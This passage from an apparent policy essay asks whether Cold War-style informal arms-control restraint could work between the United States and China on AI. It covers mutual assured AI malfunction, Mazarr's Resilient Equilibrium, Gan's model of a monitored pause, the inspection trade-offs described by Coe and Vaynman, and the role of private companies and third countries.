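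It is less clear that the statement changed what either government did. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. Bull had the same doubt about tacit agreements. Compliance with the statement is also nearly impossible to check. Lamberth and Scharre had written the year before that an adversary would probably be unable to verify limits on AI in nuclear command. The statement resembles the fissile material cuts of 1964 in both respects. It may still be useful if military planners later want to automate more of the launch process, because they would have to ask a president to go back on a public promise.

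The statement did not limit how powerful either country's AI may become. Such a limit would require both sides to give up far more, and the proposals for achieving it differ over whether to rely on threats or reassurance.

### Threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They combined it with measures to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and to keep the United States competitive. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) sums up their reasoning. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might dominate every other state, and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, either covertly, by spoiling the AI's training, or openly, by destroying the facilities.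 If every government expects this, none will dare to bid for dominance.

If this worked, and the United States and China both held back their most ambitious projects for fear of sabotage, Bull's definition could cover the result, because both would be restraining themselves and would be safer from an AI that nobody controlled. Mehmood's wording fits even more easily, since he included restraint that a rival has "induced". But in Schelling's reciprocal restraint, a government answers a breach in kind, as the United States did when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, whereas under MAIM it would answer with an attack. Bull and the other strategists of 1960 wanted arms control to remove reasons for attacking first, while MAIM requires governments to stay ready to attack first.

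Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, criticised the plan in 2025. They considered the threat hard to believe, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that governments would have no obvious threshold for attacking. The threat might also encourage haste, since a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then stop them from attacking. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough.

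Mazarr adds that MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM depends instead on the ability to make a successful first strike.

However, Hendrycks and his co-authors were partly making a prediction. They wrote that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". If that prediction is right, the danger exists whether or not any government adopts MAIM as policy, because a government that believes it is about to lose everything has a reason to attack either way.

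### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr answers that such a moment is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and by several technical routes, earlier in some fields than in others. Discoveries would still need testing and new products would still need factories, so a lead in AI would take years to turn into power. He regards terrorists with AI-designed germs and AI systems that escape control as more pressing dangers than sudden domination by a rival.

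His plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would coordinate against dangers that both fear, and the United States would show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
- The United States would learn as much as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere.
- It would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
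- It would make its society and its AI facilities harder to damage, by dispersing and hardening them and by strengthening defences against cyberattack. Mazarr considers this the most important part.

Mazarr does not mention Bull, but the promise not to attack is a clear case of restraint on the use of force, and both countries would benefit from it. The plan sets no limit on how capable AI may become, and in this respect it resembles the protected missiles that strategists favoured in 1960. Like those missiles, data centres that can survive an attack would reduce the temptation to strike first, provided each government saw the other's hardening as defensive. Gathering intelligence and investing in AI are not forms of restraint, though intelligence would help a government tell whether its rival was keeping a promise.

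Two parts of Mazarr's plan are in tension. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, but he also suggests hiding parts of the American system to protect them. If China did the same, each country would find it harder to see what the other was building and might have to plan for the worst case.

The plan would also fail if Mazarr is wrong about gradual progress. He concedes that a single decisive threshold could change how both governments behave, and that they may act on fears with little basis. But the political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender could use decoys and other means of delivery, and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions. If he is right, the United States and China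 will still share an interest in preventing general war, which was Bull's basis for arms control between enemies.

### Reassuring a rival that is behind

Even if the United States promised not to attack Chinese data centres, China would not know what the United States meant to do with superintelligence after building it. Mueller, who also has a chapter in the RAND volume, considers how a leading state could make its rival less afraid of losing. He recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate. The United States could share some technology, open its programmes to outside scrutiny, or deliberately leave its AI facilities vulnerable so that China could punish it if it abused its lead.

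Only the last of these is clearly restraint in Bull's sense. It resembles leaving cities without missile defences, as the strategists of 1960 advised. Sharing technology and information may be useful cooperation, as the hot line was, but it doesn't limit what the United States builds or deploys.

Mueller sees practical obstacles to deliberate vulnerability. The American AI industry is large and mostly privately owned, with many duplicate facilities, so it would be difficult to keep vulnerable even if the US government wanted to. Deliberate vulnerability would also conflict with Mazarr's hardening, because a government cannot maximize both protection and vulnerability.

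Mueller thinks words alone would achieve little, because a rival judges by actions and changes its mind slowly. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. This is close to Schelling's reciprocal restraint, except that the United States can respond to bad behavior by withdrawing a benefit rather than by resuming work on a weapon. Mueller also advises the leader in AI not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, but he notes that American companies have strong reasons to do so to attract investment.

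Mueller doubts that slowing the American programme would change Chinese opinion much, though it might seem the most convincing reassurance. The contributors to the volume also disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows how far the other has got, and that faster and more open progress could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is already leading companies to neglect safety and security. Bull would have accepted a slowdown only if it made both countries more secure, and if Kreps is right, it could make them less secure.

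## Whether informal restraint between AI powers could hold

Reciprocal restraint works only if each government can tell whether the other is still holding back. Governments can use satellites to count missile silos and bombers, but nobody can count AI in the same way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so the American and Chinese governments could easily disagree about who was ahead.

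Hardware is easier to see, and Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls as methods improve, and estimates of the rate range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years at the slower rate, and only three at the faster rate. A state might also spread a run across many small sites. Once it had trained a dangerous model, it could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy, so a rival would need to discover the training run before it was complete.

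### How long a monitored pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries developing AI, one six months behind the other. Each advances through its own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows and its AI gets better at helping. The follower also learns from the leader, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. That is longer than the six-month lag because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer.

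Suppose both countries agree to stop for three years, continue their safety research and pay for monitoring. Either could still advance in secret. Gan gives each country these payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it advances and the other never responds
- 1 if both race
- 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances

If monitors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent. Monitors must catch the cheat within the response window, *w*, which runs from the start of the secret advance until the cheat's gain becomes decisive. If they make *m* discoveries a month on average, their chance of finding a secret programme within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w* to deter cheating. Gan subtracts 27*m*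 from each country's payoff for monitoring. Neither country will accept a loss of more than 1.5, which is what it gains from pausing together instead of racing.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme would run faster the later it began. The window therefore shrinks even though the gap in ability stays the same.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
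|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold until month 31.8, when too little time would remain for a country that cheated to catch up before the scheduled end. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would agree to the pause. If the leader needed two months to restart, the pause would hold only until month 10.9.

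These dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence of what governments value, and assumed that computing power doubles every six months. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The conclusion that the window shrinks depends on fewer assumptions, since it follows from computing power growing while research stands still. A limit on new chips would slow the shrinkage, and a rival could check that limit more easily than a limit on research.

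Whether the pause could hold also depends on what counts as decisive. Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower overtakes it. But in the same example, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all three years, the leader would restart and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If Mazarr is right that a lead in AI takes years to turn into power, a short time in second place would do the leader little harm, and the pause would be easier to sustain than Gan's dates suggest.

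### Holding back alone or without monitoring

In Gan's example, the leader could pause alone for at most 12 months before the follower overtook it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. How long the leader can pause depends on how much the follower relies on copying. Gan's follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from copying, but this figure follows from the assumed catch-up time and nobody has measured it. A follower that relied only on its own research would catch up in six months.

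In Gan's scenario, a pause by the leading country alone still reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. But a joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months reduces the chance to 7 percent. These figures hold only if the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced stage. If the other country's programme continues after that, the chance is 94 percent with the leader's solo pause and 79 percent with the 24-month joint pause.

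Without monitoring, each country in Gan's game does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race. But Gan's countries make this choice only once. In the repeated game discussed earlier, fear of later retaliation could restrain both sides, provided each noticed a breach soon enough. Spies and satellites can detect some breaches without any agreement. Tacit restraint in AI is therefore possible in principle, but only over activities that intelligence agencies can detect early. Barnett thinks almost any sustained restraint requires international verification, though he has in mind governments that want a high degree of assurance.

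### What inspections would expose

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom admit inspectors, even when they fear cheating, because inspections may also expose military weaknesses. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. The inspected state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying without revealing so much that it endangers itself, and sometimes no level of openness achieves both.

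Coe and Vaynman first consider a deal without inspectors, which is the usual condition of informal restraint. One state agrees not to arm, and the other relies on its own intelligence. Such a deal can work if

*d*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *dλG* − *k*

Here *S* is the two states' combined gain from the deal, *λ* is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is the gain from success compared with the punishment for cheating, *k* is the cost of arming, and *d* is again the value of the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the most a state that cheats can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Inspections raise *τ*, but they may leave the inspected state worse off if war breaks out.

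After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman find that Iraq was not hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were. The most successful agreement of that period limited battleship construction, which spies could check. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each side could monitor on its own.

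*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this argument to data centres. A large one is easy to find because it uses so much power, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works. AI increases this risk because it can extract secrets from records that look harmless. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reports only whether a country is complying and lets that country check what has been disclosed. Researchers have reduced leaks of this kind in six small test tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a hostile government.

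Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it reveals. In Gan's example, no pause is possible if monitoring takes twice the resources, so even a moderate loss of security could make the pause much shorter.

The trade-off is less of a problem for informal restraint than for a treaty with inspectors, because governments can confine informal restraint to what they can already see of each other. For AI this would mean limiting the number and size of data centres rather than the work they do. Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a complete test ban, and Khrushchev offered three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments rather than findings of seismology. He suggests that the United States and China might begin by declaring large training runs in advance,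 without limiting what they build. Bull might have classed this with the hot line, since it would restrict secrecy more than armaments.

### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to join an agreement and then break it. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. In their view, China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware that runs them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing.

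China's bad faith would not be enough to rule out arms control. Gan assumes that each country would cheat if it could get away with it, and Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals need no trust if monitoring is good enough. Dodge and Hochberg's case therefore depends on their further claim that verification is almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. This is a good objection to limits on how countries use AI, but it is weaker against limits on chips and data centres, because Dodge and Hochberg's own plan requires governments to keep track of chips. They report that smugglers already evade American export controls, which counts against both their plan and limits on chips.

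Their point about courts hardly applies to restraint that the United States adopts by choice, since no treaty would oblige it to continue if China cheated. Their point about relative position still applies, because a leader that pauses can restart whenever it likes but cannot recover the lost months. That argument is much weaker against steps that would hardly set the leader back, such as a promise not to attack Chinese data centres. If China did nothing in return, the United States would be roughly where it was before.

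McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, recommends starting with voluntary steps. He borrows a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one power acts first and keeps trying to persuade the others to follow. He thinks the European Union is most likely to begin, partly because it trails in AI and would benefit from a slower race. For the same reason, a European step would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

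Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they attribute much of the talk of a race to American companies and officials. They think an American dash for superintelligence could provoke China to race. Their evidence concerns what China says and does in public, so it cannot exclude a secret programme. Bull's doubt about tacit agreements also applies here. If China does not want to race, it is not exercising restraint, and it might start racing if it changed its mind.

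Rendall and colleagues also argue that safety research is worthwhile even if only one country does it, since no government wants its rival to lose control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Gan's figures support the argument. If both countries' programmes run to completion, a 12-month pause that the leader uses for safety research leaves a 94 percent chance of catastrophe, but the chance falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns. Safety research does not depend on China's good faith, though it is not arms control in Bull's sense because it sets no limits.

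### A civilian technology built by companies

Bull's definition concerns armaments, and most AI is not a weapon. Dodge and Hochberg call treating AI as a weapon a "category error" because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over chips, energy and talent. But the 1964 cuts in fissile material production also restricted an input, and enriched uranium fuels power stations as well as bombs. So a government can practise arms control over something with civilian uses if it holds back because of the military consequences.

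The civilian stakes are much larger with AI, however. Johnson gave up uranium that the United States did not need, whereas a general halt to AI development would also delay new medicines and economic growth. Limits on particular military uses fit easily within Bull's definition of arms control, but a general halt would reach far beyond armaments policy, and governments would also have to justify it on other grounds.

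Companies also make informal restraint harder in practice. McNamara observes that governments build and guard nuclear weapons but have less control over the private firms that lead in AI. Johnson could order government reactors closed, but a president who promised China a limit on training would probably need a law to make American companies obey it. An informal agreement might therefore require formal domestic regulation. Dodge and Hochberg's worry about courts would then apply again, although Congress could write the law so that it lapsed if China cheated.

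A company may also restrain itself. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic first gave access to a select group of defenders. Because this was one company's decision and not government policy, Chinese officials could not infer from it what the American government intended, or whether a competitor would soon release a similar model. Such restraint would count as arms control in Bull's sense only if the government made it its own policy.

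### States outside a US–China understanding

Restraint that suited the United States and China might not suit other states. In "Arms Control and World Order" (1976), Bull complained that Soviet-American arms control served both powers' interest in preserving "the existing distribution of power", even as it made nuclear war less likely. He had said in a 1974 address, which O'Neill describes in *Remembering Hedley* (Bell and Thatcher 2008), that the first few nuclear states could not expect to keep their monopoly for ever. He thought it pointless to urge India to forgo nuclear weapons while they still brought their owners security and prestige.

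China made the same complaint in 1963, when it and Albania led the opposition to the test ban presented by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Spectator (1963) compared the dispute to the one between haves and have-nots. China tested its first bomb a year later, and it would be one of the two powers setting the terms of an understanding on AI.

Bull accepted that great powers had a special role, as long as they performed the duties that came with it. He thought international order depended heavily on their willingness to uphold common rules. But in *The Great Irresponsibles?* (1980), he questioned whether the United States and the Soviet Union were still doing so.

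Scher and colleagues propose a council, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above a certain size everywhere and require any group of more than 16 advanced chips to be in a monitored facility. Members would impose sanctions on countries that refused and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects. The limit on training runs would also apply to the United States and China, which makes the plan more equal than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But everyone could continue using existing models, so countries with leading AI companies would keep much of their advantage.

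The United States and China would face the same choice under an informal understanding. Scher and colleagues expect that if the two left other countries alone, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. If the two countries held the others back, they would be protecting their own lead and giving the others a reason to evade the limits.

Other countries would also gain from a successful pause, since an AI catastrophe would spread beyond the country that caused it. Scher and colleagues would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining. Such promises would be harder to enforce under a private understanding between two governments. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons can at least point to the nuclear powers' written promise to disarm eventually.
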